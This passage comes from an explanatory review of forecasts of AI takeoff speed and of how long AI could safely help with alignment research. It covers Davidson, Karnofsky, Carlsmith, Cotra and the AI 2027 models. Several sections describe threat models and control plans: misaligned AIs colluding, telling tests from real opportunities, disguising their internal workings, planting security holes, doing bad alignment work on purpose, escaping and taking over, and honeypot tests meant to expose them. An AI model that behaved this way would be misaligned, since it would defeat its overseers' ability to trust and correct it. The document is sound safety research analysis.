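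With r = 2, the next five doublings would together take only one more month. The equation has no built-in limit, so it predicts infinitely many doublings in a finite time. In reality, r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that any algorithm could do on the available chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above the level of the first automated researchers.

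### What r might be

Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For computer science as a whole, for example, they estimate that algorithms improved by an average of 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, though they advise taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

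Eth and Davidson raise their estimates of r to account for gains that such measurements miss. Techniques applied after training can multiply the benefits of better training algorithms, which might increase r by a factor of up to two. New capabilities might plausibly double it again. Both adjustments are judgements. The resulting range for r is about 1 to 4, compared with the 1.25 Davidson used for software in 2023.

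Like Aschenbrenner's, this evidence comes from years in which the supply of chips was growing. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range for r to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed chips. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below, so their range doesn't settle which would happen. They call a software explosion "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident either way.

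Even without an explosion, progress might be fast for a while right after automation. In the example with r = 0.5, software doubles twice in six months and has almost doubled a third time by the end of the first year, compared with two doublings a year at the current pace. The authors expect that such a "fizzle" could still produce about a year's worth of progress at today's overall rate, counting both chips and software, just when AI has become able to do AI research by itself.

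The first automated researchers might also be slow and expensive. Eth and Davidson estimate that the chips used to train such an AI could run millions of copies. But if each copy needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect this phase to last between months and a few years, ending as the AI becomes cheaper to run. This period could be useful for alignment research because the AI could do any research task but couldn't yet transform itself in a few weeks.

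### Several years of progress in one

Estimating the window from r requires an assumption about how much better than the first fully automated researcher an AI must be before it is too dangerous to rely on. Eth and Davidson don't give one. Suppose the window opens when AI can do all of AI research and closes after ten more doublings of software, or five years of software progress at the current pace. If the first doubling takes two months, the window would last just under seven months with r = 2, twenty months with r = 1, and about 170 years with r = 0.5. In the last case, growth in the supply of chips would in practice close the window long before software progress did.

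In the seven-month case, the second half of the software progress comes in the last month. If alignment research sped up at the same rate as software research, half of the alignment research would come in that month too.

Davidson and Houlden's follow-up paper for Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates the probabilities of different amounts of progress. Their simulation has three uncertain inputs: r, how much faster software progress becomes when AI first takes over the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. A year of progress means the recent annual gains from chips and algorithms combined, though in the simulation all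 of the progress comes from software.

These odds translate more directly into window lengths. If AI becomes untrustworthy after three more years' worth of progress, the chance that the window lasts less than a year is about 60%. If it takes ten years' worth, the chance is only about 20%. The disagreement over where danger begins therefore matters as much as the disagreement over r. In this table, all the markers for the two 2025 models are assumptions added to the authors' figures:

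| Basis | Opening marker | Closing marker | Window length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 probabilities | 20% of all cognitive tasks | 100% of all cognitive tasks | Median 3 years, 80% interval 0.3 to 20 |
| Davidson's 2023 probabilities | 20% of software and hardware R&D | 100% of software and hardware R&D | Median 5 years, 80% interval 1 to 25 |
| Davidson's 2023 best guess | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Less than 1 year |
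| Worked example, r = 2 | AI can do all of AI research | 5 years of software progress later | About 7 months |
| Worked example, r = 1 | AI can do all of AI research | 5 years of software progress later | 20 months |
| Davidson and Houlden's 2025 odds | AI can do all of AI research | 3 years of AI progress later | About 60% chance of less than 1 year |
| Davidson and Houlden's 2025 odds | AI can do all of AI research | 10 years of AI progress later | About 20% chance of less than 1 year |

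The limits of software are the most speculative part of the simulation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* bases its estimates of them on interviews with various people about how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain, and others then reviewed the answers. In a comment on the paper's LessWrong copy, one of its authors accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the simulation's range, and that a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. For alignment, this would mainly matter if AI became too dangerous to rely on only after many years' worth of progress. If that happened after three years' worth, it would make little difference whether software could go on improving for another thirty.

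Eth and Davidson would rather not leave the length of the window to these odds, so they suggest that companies commit to not building AI that speeds up software progress beyond some limit, for example five times the recent pace, until certain precautions are in place. One precaution is alignment and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned AI from "poisoning" the development of its successors. Much of the alignment work would then have to be finished before the explosion began, with help from AIs that could do only part of the research.

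### Whether experiments run out of chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, which Bradbury also raised against Aschenbrenner. Eth and Davidson reply, much as Aschenbrenner did, that experiments could be made more efficient, smaller and better chosen. If a researcher could train a model of GPT-3's quality on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments that once required a data centre. OpenAI has already predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts or the software tools around an existing model.

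Eth and Davidson concede that some easy algorithmic improvements may come from growth in computing power. Each time researchers have enough chips for larger models, they can look for algorithms that work only at the new scale. With a fixed number of chips, they would have to keep searching at the old scale and might run out of good ideas sooner.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company with enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, the two are complements, and extra researchers become less and less useful until the company gets more chips.

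In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires returns to research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is roughly Eth and Davidson's condition. If σ is below 1, the requirement is much stronger, because each improvement must make the next so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so they think whether an explosion can happen depends largely on σ.

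They estimated σ from how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. In the simpler version, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute accompanied a 2.6% rise in compute per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other and an explosion is possible.

The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimate is σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional large experiments.

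The main question is therefore how large an experiment must be to be informative. If experiments on a GPT-3-class model are still informative years later, better algorithms keep reducing the compute each experiment needs, as Eth and Davidson argue. If researchers need to test ideas near the scale of the best current model, better algorithms don't increase the number of tests, because a company with a fixed number of chips can still do only so many runs of that size. Learning to use smaller experiments gives only a one-time gain if those experiments must stay a fixed fraction of the best model's size. To avoid the bottleneck permanently, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

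Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right, and their data are limited to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The standard errors are small enough that each version appears to rule out the other, so the conflict comes from the assumptions rather than noise. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training.

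This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant by construction, which is especially damaging to the pessimistic estimate, as they acknowledge. Training compute also appears on both sides of that regression, so its very close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it looks. The optimistic estimate has a problem too, because if the simpler version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

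Two theoretical papers from late 2026 address the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* extends a model of AI improving itself to include compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and data. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback without necessarily stopping it, as could a shortage of human labour if AI can do only some parts of research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI labour takes over from human labour but deliberately leaves out limits on experiments and training, so it isn't evidence for either side.

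Training time could slow progress even if experiments didn't. Large training runs have taken months, but the later doublings in the example with r = 2 take only days or weeks. Eth and Davidson answer that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, the company could train in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The delay would lengthen the alignment window if the company kept using its existing AIs for alignment research while it trained the next one.

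A shortage of chips for experiments could be good for alignment in a similar way. In Whitfill and Wu's production function, if σ is 0.5 and research starts out depending equally on researchers and compute, an unlimited number of AI researchers would at most double the research effort going into better algorithms. If compute has only a tenth of the weight, the limit is a tenfold increase. Capabilities progress would speed up for a while and then level off, leaving a company with a huge number of AI researchers and too few chips for their experiments. The company could put them to work on alignment research that needs few experiments, but experimental alignment research would compete with capabilities research for the same chips.

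## Essays from Open Philanthropy on using AI for safety work

While Davidson was estimating how long takeoff would last, some of his colleagues at Open Philanthropy were working out what people should do during it. Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the organisation, and Carlsmith wrote essays on using AI to make later AI safe, and Cotra forecast when this might become possible. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky has joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and Cotra has moved to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

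### A lead of six months to two years

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines an AI company called Magma, a name he takes from Cotra. Magma has good reason to think that within a year it can build transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying such an AI. Karnofsky assumes this lead rather than forecasting it, because he wanted to know what people could do if all this happened very soon, in a world much like that of 2022.

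Magma has only until a less careful company is ready to deploy its own AI, whatever state Magma's AI is in by then. Waiting is therefore risky, but so is going ahead, because Magma's AI may itself be misaligned and take over.

Magma first needs an AI it can safely use. It divides difficult tasks into pieces small enough for people to check, so that training doesn't accidentally reward deception. It searches for unusual situations in which the AI misbehaves and trains the misbehaviour away. It also has AIs check one another's work and gives them different abilities, information and incentives to make collusion harder.

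Karnofsky also suggests tempting an AI to reveal bad intentions. Magma could promise to spend $10 million running a virtual world in which the AI can seize control, and then to shut down both the world and the AI whatever happens. An AI that wanted power would have little reason to behave well, because good behaviour wouldn't save it. It might still hold back in the remote hope that a later AI would take over and reward it.

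If these methods work, Magma can use its AI to do alignment research, fix security holes that a misaligned AI might exploit, and help governments detect dangerous projects. Better defences would reduce the danger from careless rivals for a while. Magma could use that time to build a more capable AI and repeat the process.

The alignment window would probably be shorter than Magma's lead, since the AI can't do much of the research until Magma has made it safe enough to use. Karnofsky doesn't say how the lead would be split between preparation and research, but if preparation took four months, a six-month lead would leave two months for AI-led research and a two-year lead would leave twenty. Some jobs, such as developing a secure operating system, may also take a long time even with AI help.

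The plan fails if AI suddenly becomes much more capable than the people and systems supervising it. Such an AI could tell a test from a real opportunity, disguise its internal workings and suggest security improvements that contained new holes. Karnofsky doubts any of his measures would help at that point, and he suspects that many of those most confident of failure are picturing such a jump.

Others have told Karnofsky that Magma could avoid the jump. Even if someone discovered a vastly better algorithm overnight, the company could run it with little computing power, get an AI only slightly more capable than the ones it already trusted, and have the trusted AIs supervise it. Karnofsky found this plausible and didn't know of a good answer to it. But even if small steps are possible, a company with a rival six months behind might not take them.

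### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes this contest as one between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further. In the safety loop, people use the AI they can already run safely to improve their safety methods, which lets them safely run more capable AI. For things to go well, the safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

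Carlsmith includes more than alignment research in the safety loop. AI might also forecast how dangerous the next model will be, or help rival governments verify that neither is breaking an agreement to slow down. He notes that a drawback of slowing down is that safety researchers would have to work with the AI they already had.

The sweet spot is the range of capability in which AI can radically improve safety but has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen this range. For example, an AI that could escape and take over when cybersecurity is poor might be unable to if it were good. AI can also help build these defences.

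Carlsmith calls the zone beyond it the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligence will probably have to enter this zone, because precautions alone are unlikely to contain it. The zone is far more dangerous if a single AI could easily take over by many routes than if many AIs would have to cooperate on a difficult plan.

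In Carlsmith's view, AI can keep helping with alignment research in the spicy zone, where it is able to take over, if people have learned enough about shaping its motives. The alignment window closes at that point only if people still can't trust the AI.

### Turning the sweet spot into a length of time

Carlsmith gives no date for the sweet spot and doesn't estimate how long it will last, because he defines it by what AI can do. He does name the things that would determine its length: how wide the range is, how fast AI moves through it by default, and how much people can slow it down. Suppose the range is as wide as the progress AI now makes in G months, that AI research has become v times faster, and that people manage to pause for P months. The sweet spot then lasts

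T = G/v + P

In an invented example, G is 24 months and any pause lasts six months. The table also assumes that AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally, and that it stays just as useful during the pause.

| Speed of progress | Length without a pause | Alignment work at the human pace | Length with a pause | Alignment work at the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months | 36 months |
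| 10 times | 2.4 months | 24 months | 8.4 months | 84 months |

Without a pause, the amount of alignment work is the same at either speed, because the faster research exactly makes up for the shorter time. A six-month pause at the higher speed adds 60 months of work, compared with six months of work if the pause came before AI could help.

This is Carlsmith's main reason for thinking that people who can slow AI only for a limited time should do so in the sweet spot. He associates a similar strategy with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group. He isn't certain this timing is right, because the total time available for slowing down may not be fixed. An earlier slowdown would give governments and companies practice and make a later one easier. People also have good reason to doubt that a company racing to the edge of danger will keep its promise to stop at the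 last moment.

### Why Carlsmith starts with experiments

The example assumes that AI can do alignment research well and that people can tell when it has. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. If an AI invents a tool for detecting lies, for instance, researchers can train a model to lie on certain questions and see whether the tool catches it. They have no comparable test for an argument that a training method will still work on a superintelligence.

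AI could help people evaluate such arguments, for example by pointing out mistakes, but Carlsmith doesn't know how much this can help. He finds it hard to believe that such help would let average online crowdworkers judge new string theory research. The alternative is to judge the AI rather than its answer, by studying the kind of generalisation that Aschenbrenner hopes for.

Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental work first and use it to improve these evaluation methods. A huge number of AIs working as researchers could test whether AI-assisted review catches planted errors, or whether a model that is honest on easy questions is also honest on hard ones. With better methods, people could start trusting AI with conceptual research. The alignment window would then open in two stages, and experimental help might arrive well before an "alignment MVP", Carlsmith's term for an AI that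 matches the best human experts across the whole field.

He thinks an AI at that level could run the research by itself without replacing people completely. They could review the results while it worked and step in when they found a problem, so checking wouldn't necessarily delay the research.

AI may take too long to become good enough at alignment research. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts who can grade an AI's attempts. General scientific ability might also arrive late in an intelligence explosion, when much of the available time has passed and scheming is more likely. Even then, Carlsmith sees some value in AI-run experiments, because they might produce evidence that people can't make superintelligence safe, which could persuade people not to build it.

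### Cotra's changing dates

Between 2020 and 2025, Cotra's forecast for advanced AI moved about two decades earlier. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford the computing power needed to match the human brain, and its median date for AGI was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. By October 2025, she thought AI would probably surpass the top human experts at any work done remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. The two milestones aren't identical, but the change is far too large for the definitions to explain.

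The October date comes from the podcast interview in which Cotra set out her conditions for using AI in safety research. That interview, 80,000 Hours' *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, came out in February 2026, but she recorded it four months earlier, while she was still at Open Philanthropy. It therefore predates the forecasts for the end of 2026 that she published in January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence:

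| Milestone by the end of 2026 | Cotra's definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | The leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25% | 10% |
| AI that surpasses top experts | AI beats the world's leading expert in any field, at a similar cost and speed | 5% |
| Self-sufficient AI | AIs and their machines could survive and multiply if all humans died | 2.5% |
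| Unrecoverable loss of control | Not even the US military could destroy the AIs or regain control of them | 0.5% |

AI that surpassed every top expert could also do AI research, so nearly all of Cotra's 5% for the second milestone must fall within her 10% for the first. Her numbers imply that if AI research is automated by the end of 2026, there is about a 50% chance that AI also surpasses the top experts by then. In those cases, the window between the two milestones would last only months. She says the main way this could happen is that AI research is automated in mid-2026 and a rapid intelligence explosion follows by December.

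Loss of control has a twentieth of the probability of automation, but this is only partly reassuring because the count stops on 31 December. It leaves out any case in which AI research is automated in November and people lose control the following spring.

By March, Cotra considered some of her January forecasts far too cautious. She had expected AI to complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time by the end of the year. After METR tested Anthropic's newest model in February, she raised that forecast to over 100 hours in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's estimate for the model was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

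She kept her probability of full automation in 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had told her this was rather high, but the new results made it seem about right again. AI still seemed to lack research judgement and creativity. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, but she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out automation in 2026.

Cotra reasoned partly that long projects consist largely of shorter ones. If AI could reliably do tasks that take a person two weeks, one AI might divide a year-long project into two-week pieces and give them to other AIs. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project so neatly might take two months. If it worked even fairly well, AI could take on large research projects sooner than the trend in task length suggests.

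Cotra's estimate of how long the last stage will take has changed much less than her dates. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an earlier essay, she and the journalist Kelsey Piper argued that AI able to replace a lab's whole staff could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. In October 2025 she expected this to take about 12 months by default. Her newer dates therefore bring this stage closer without making it longer, which leaves people less time to prepare.

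In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) also considers it plausible that AI could survive without people within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. That could be a later end to the window than superintelligence. Until then, even a very capable misaligned AI would need people to run the power stations and chip factories it depended on, though it could still do enormous damage, or control people rather than kill them.

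### What to do with the last year

If there were clear evidence that an intelligence explosion had begun, Cotra would want companies to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people from it. She told 80,000 Hours that this would include alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, preparing for engineered diseases, and helping people negotiate and make decisions. Some of this work, such as stockpiling protective equipment, should start much earlier because it takes a long time even with brilliant advice.

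AI might be poor at some of these jobs, since companies have worked hardest on making it good at coding. Cotra hopes to address this by using an AI that can run most of an AI lab's research to help train another that is better at biology or moral philosophy.

Cotra sees this plan as compatible with a pause. By default, companies would spend almost all their AI labour on making more and better AI, while in a complete pause they would spend none on it. She wants them to choose something in between, and would prefer AI capabilities to increase slowly over many years rather than stop for ten years and then increase suddenly. Making AI slightly more capable might be worthwhile if the resulting AI was much better at defence and still controllable.

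People also have to decide how closely to check the AI's work. Checking everything would be safe but slow, and relying on unchecked work would give the AI an opportunity to take over. A misaligned AI would have reasons to do bad work on alignment and on almost any kind of defence. Cotra is fairly optimistic that monitoring and other control methods could still get useful work out of early systems.

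She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't put enough effort into it. A company with AI equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. Those 100 could outnumber its human safety staff and still be far too few to keep up. A forecast that applies the AI R&D progress multiplier to alignment research would greatly overestimate the alignment work done at such a company.

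When Cotra gave the interview, no leading company had said what share of its AI labour it would redirect to safety. She doubts that a law requiring half would be easy to enforce, because auditors would have to decide what counted as safety research. She would like companies to raise the share gradually, because large organisations find sudden changes difficult and competitive pressure will be strongest at the end.

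Outside funders could do some of the work themselves. At the time, over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for salaries, and Cotra suggested it might later spend billions on AI labour instead. It would need a company willing to sell access to its best models, and the price might rise steeply during an intelligence explosion. Owning chips, or shares in chipmakers such as Nvidia, would offset some of that cost. She expected companies to still be selling their best models when the explosion began, because the leading companies would probably be within about a month of each other.

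### The claim that the window has no width

None of this would work if AI became dangerous before it could help much. Carlsmith uses the term "no sweet spot view" for the claim that any AI able to contribute substantially to safety could already disempower humanity, whatever precautions people had taken. If so, people would have to align the AI before they could safely ask it for help with alignment. Carlsmith quotes Connor Leahy and colleagues, who call this an "ordering error" and complain that in such plans alignment gets solved along the way without anyone explaining how.

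Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have a more radical position. According to an early 2024 summary that Carlsmith cites, they think people aren't currently intelligent enough to attempt the technical problem. They would first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Carlsmith notes that this would probably take so long that the world would need a sustained pause.

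Part of the disagreement is about how much a single AI has to do. Yudkowsky has written of an AI that saves the world through one "pivotal" feat of superhuman engineering. An AI capable of that would be dangerous almost by definition. Carlsmith thinks safety could instead improve through a very large number of smaller contributions by many different systems and people. For example, an AI doesn't need to be able to outwit a government to spend a few hours on a closely monitored interpretability experiment.

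Carlsmith also expects any AI capable of taking over to be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to align its own successors. He concludes that somebody will probably have an AI able to do this research for at least some time before people lose control. This is a reason to doubt that the danger comes first, but the ability to do the research might still arrive only a week before the ability to take over.

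Carlsmith admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. But a long global pause would be very hard to achieve, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up on the most powerful tool available without seriously trying to use it. Someone who thinks there is no sweet spot could reply that trying is itself dangerous because it gives companies an excuse to keep building, a worry Carlsmith also lists.

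A single scale of capability also oversimplifies the dispute, because either usefulness or danger has to come first on it. A critic in the essay's comments accepted the scale as part of a toy model but thought Carlsmith's categories described the debate better than they described future AI. Real systems have uneven abilities. One that was excellent at running experiments but poor at hacking or manipulation would widen the window. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, described the opposite case, in which a specialised AI could design dangerous viruses before any AI could work out how to defend against them.

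Carlsmith's reply to MIRI is most convincing for experimental research, which people can split into small tasks and check. It is much weaker for conceptual research, where a good answer may require one AI to understand the whole problem better than its supervisors do. If making superintelligence safe depends mainly on that kind of conceptual work, there could be a year or more when AI is both useful and safe enough to rely on for experiments, but no such period for the work that matters most.

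## The models behind the AI 2027 dates and the criticism of them

*AI 2027* dates its milestones to the month, and it was published in April 2025 with two forecasting models meant to explain why those months were plausible. One estimates when the superhuman coder arrives, and the other estimates how long AI then takes to reach superintelligence. The story's dates don't come directly from the simulations, because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the models after they had fixed the sequence of events.

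### From 15-minute tasks to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated the coder's arrival in two ways. The simpler way extends the trend in AI's "time horizon", METR's term for the length of task that AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the horizon to double about every 4.5 months.

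They disagreed about how long the horizon must be before an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland chose such a long horizon because METR's tasks give clearer feedback than real projects do, and because METR didn't compare AI with the best engineers working on code they already knew.

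Growing from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or just over six years at 4.5 months each. Lifland gave this steady exponential growth a 45% probability. He gave another 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, shortening the six years to about three. He gave the remaining 10% to slowing growth. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI takes on more of the research. Lifland's median was August 2027.

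Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. He and Jurkovic first estimate when AI will match what the best human could do on these tasks in eight hours. They then estimate how much more progress it would need to do the real work of an AI company's engineers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent estimates. These are the medians, in months of progress at the speed of 2024:

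| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

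The columns add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. FutureSearch's total is much larger mainly because its forecasters doubted that skill on tidy tasks would carry over to untidy ones. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting a starting solution until the score rose. A real project has no such score, and its dozens of stakeholders may have unclear and changing wishes. FutureSearch also thought that training AI on very large codebases might require hard-to-generate synthetic data.

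The forecasters then adjusted the results for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. Their medians and 80% intervals for the superhuman coder in April 2025 were:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| RE-Bench and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
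| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All three overall medians were later than the scenario's March 2027, although 2027 was among the models' most likely single years.

### Turning human years into calendar months

The takeoff model starts with the superhuman coder and then has three more milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing experiments, with the same advantage in speed and numbers as the superhuman coder. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median one. A superintelligence has this kind of lead in every cognitive task.

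For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need if they had no help from AI and no additional training compute. They then divide by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises during the step. If people alone would need H years, and the multiplier rises exponentially with progress from m₀ to m₁, the step takes

T = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) / ln(m₁/m₀)

For the first step, H is four years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so

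T = 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.61 = 0.4 years

or about 4.8 months. *AI 2027* has the step take from March to August. The same formula gives the last column for the other steps:

| Step | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time from the medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
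| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

At these medians, 118 years of human research would take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations, which sample from the full range of human-only times, gave similar medians for each step. The simulated median for the first step was 0.3 years, slightly below the formula's result, because in 15% of cases the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

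The human-only times are mostly based on judgement. For the first step, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people might need two years if the missing skills only required new training tasks, and about five if they required much more compute or a scientific advance. The 19 years for the second step come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the company has accumulated ten years' worth of research when AI matches its median researcher, and that five more years would bring AI up to its best one, which multiplies total research by 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so total research has to be multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which takes 19 more years. If getting from median to best took ten years instead of five, the second step would take 60 years.

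The multipliers are no better supported. To get the 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed the size of several benefits of fast coding. A company could give most of its chips to one urgent project at a time, which might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times, and it could also run smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruined one. Multiplying the guesses gave 5.8. Extending this method to the superhuman researcher gave 417, which they thought was too high, so they relied instead on survey answers of about 25. They acknowledge that the implausible 417 is also a reason to lower the 5. One survey asked only eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and another asked only five people from leading AI companies.

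If alignment research sped up as much as algorithmic progress, the model would give about four years of alignment work at the human pace before the superhuman AI researcher arrived. In *AI 2027*, an adversarially misaligned AI appears a month later, in September. That month would add a little over two years of work, for a total of about six. About a third of the work would therefore be done in the last month before the AI became untrustworthy, by systems already better at research than the people checking their work.

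FutureSearch expected this part to go more slowly too. Its median was 0.55 years for the first step and one year for the second. The second figure is more than three times Kokotajlo and Lifland's, even though FutureSearch's forecasters thought people alone would need only 11.5 years for that step. They apparently expected AI to speed up the work much less.

### Whether the slowest task limits the rest

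Some critics reject multipliers this high because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can go at most ten times faster, however fast everything else becomes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can improve the choice of experiments as well as the speed of work. Suppose coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Progress would still triple if AI chose experiments that were three times as valuable, even though Amdahl's law would seem to limit the gain to a doubling.

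This is a good answer to the simple version of the law, but it makes the forecast depend on how much better than people AI can become at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's evidence comes from differences among people. In their survey of eight, the median answer was that a company whose researchers were all as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. Choosing better experiments accounted for about a factor of three. They infer that AI could become much better than the best humans, but say that this is speculative.

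The objection is also weaker once there is a superhuman AI researcher, because by definition this AI does the whole job 30 times as fast as the best human. Experiments that take time to run can still delay research, but there are no longer any tasks that only people can do. If AI remains poor at one essential part of the research, the superhuman researcher will arrive later, which casts doubt on the estimate of four human-only years rather than on the multiplier of 25.

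It matters for alignment which of the two numbers is wrong. The first step would take about a year if people alone needed ten years for it and the multiplier still rose from 5 to 25. It would also take about a year if people alone needed only four years but the multiplier rose from 2 to 10. If alignment research sped up equally, the window would contain ten years of alignment work in the first case and four in the second.

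### titotal's critique and the corrections

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and physicist by training, published a long critique of the model that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither strong theory behind it nor a good fit to past data. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several mistakes but rejected most of the objections.

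The main dispute was over the superexponential curve. If the time horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Starting from March 2025, the curve reaches infinity by the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon and even if AI doesn't help with the research. The horizon reaches ten years of work after about 37 months and 1,200 years after about 41, so Lifland's enormous uncertainty about the required horizon changes the date by only a few months.

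The AI Futures Project agreed that it had explained the curve poorly but now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. It argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures the horizon by what people can do. For AI to reach that point with finite effective compute, the trend has to bend upwards at some point. Long tasks also have more skills in common than short ones do, so an AI that can manage a thousand-year project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

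These are fair reasons to expect the trend to steepen eventually, but they don't show that it had started to by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate. In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic said it was unclear how much the argument from infinity applied to the range they were forecasting. They also withdrew another argument, that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakens the case for a steepening trend.

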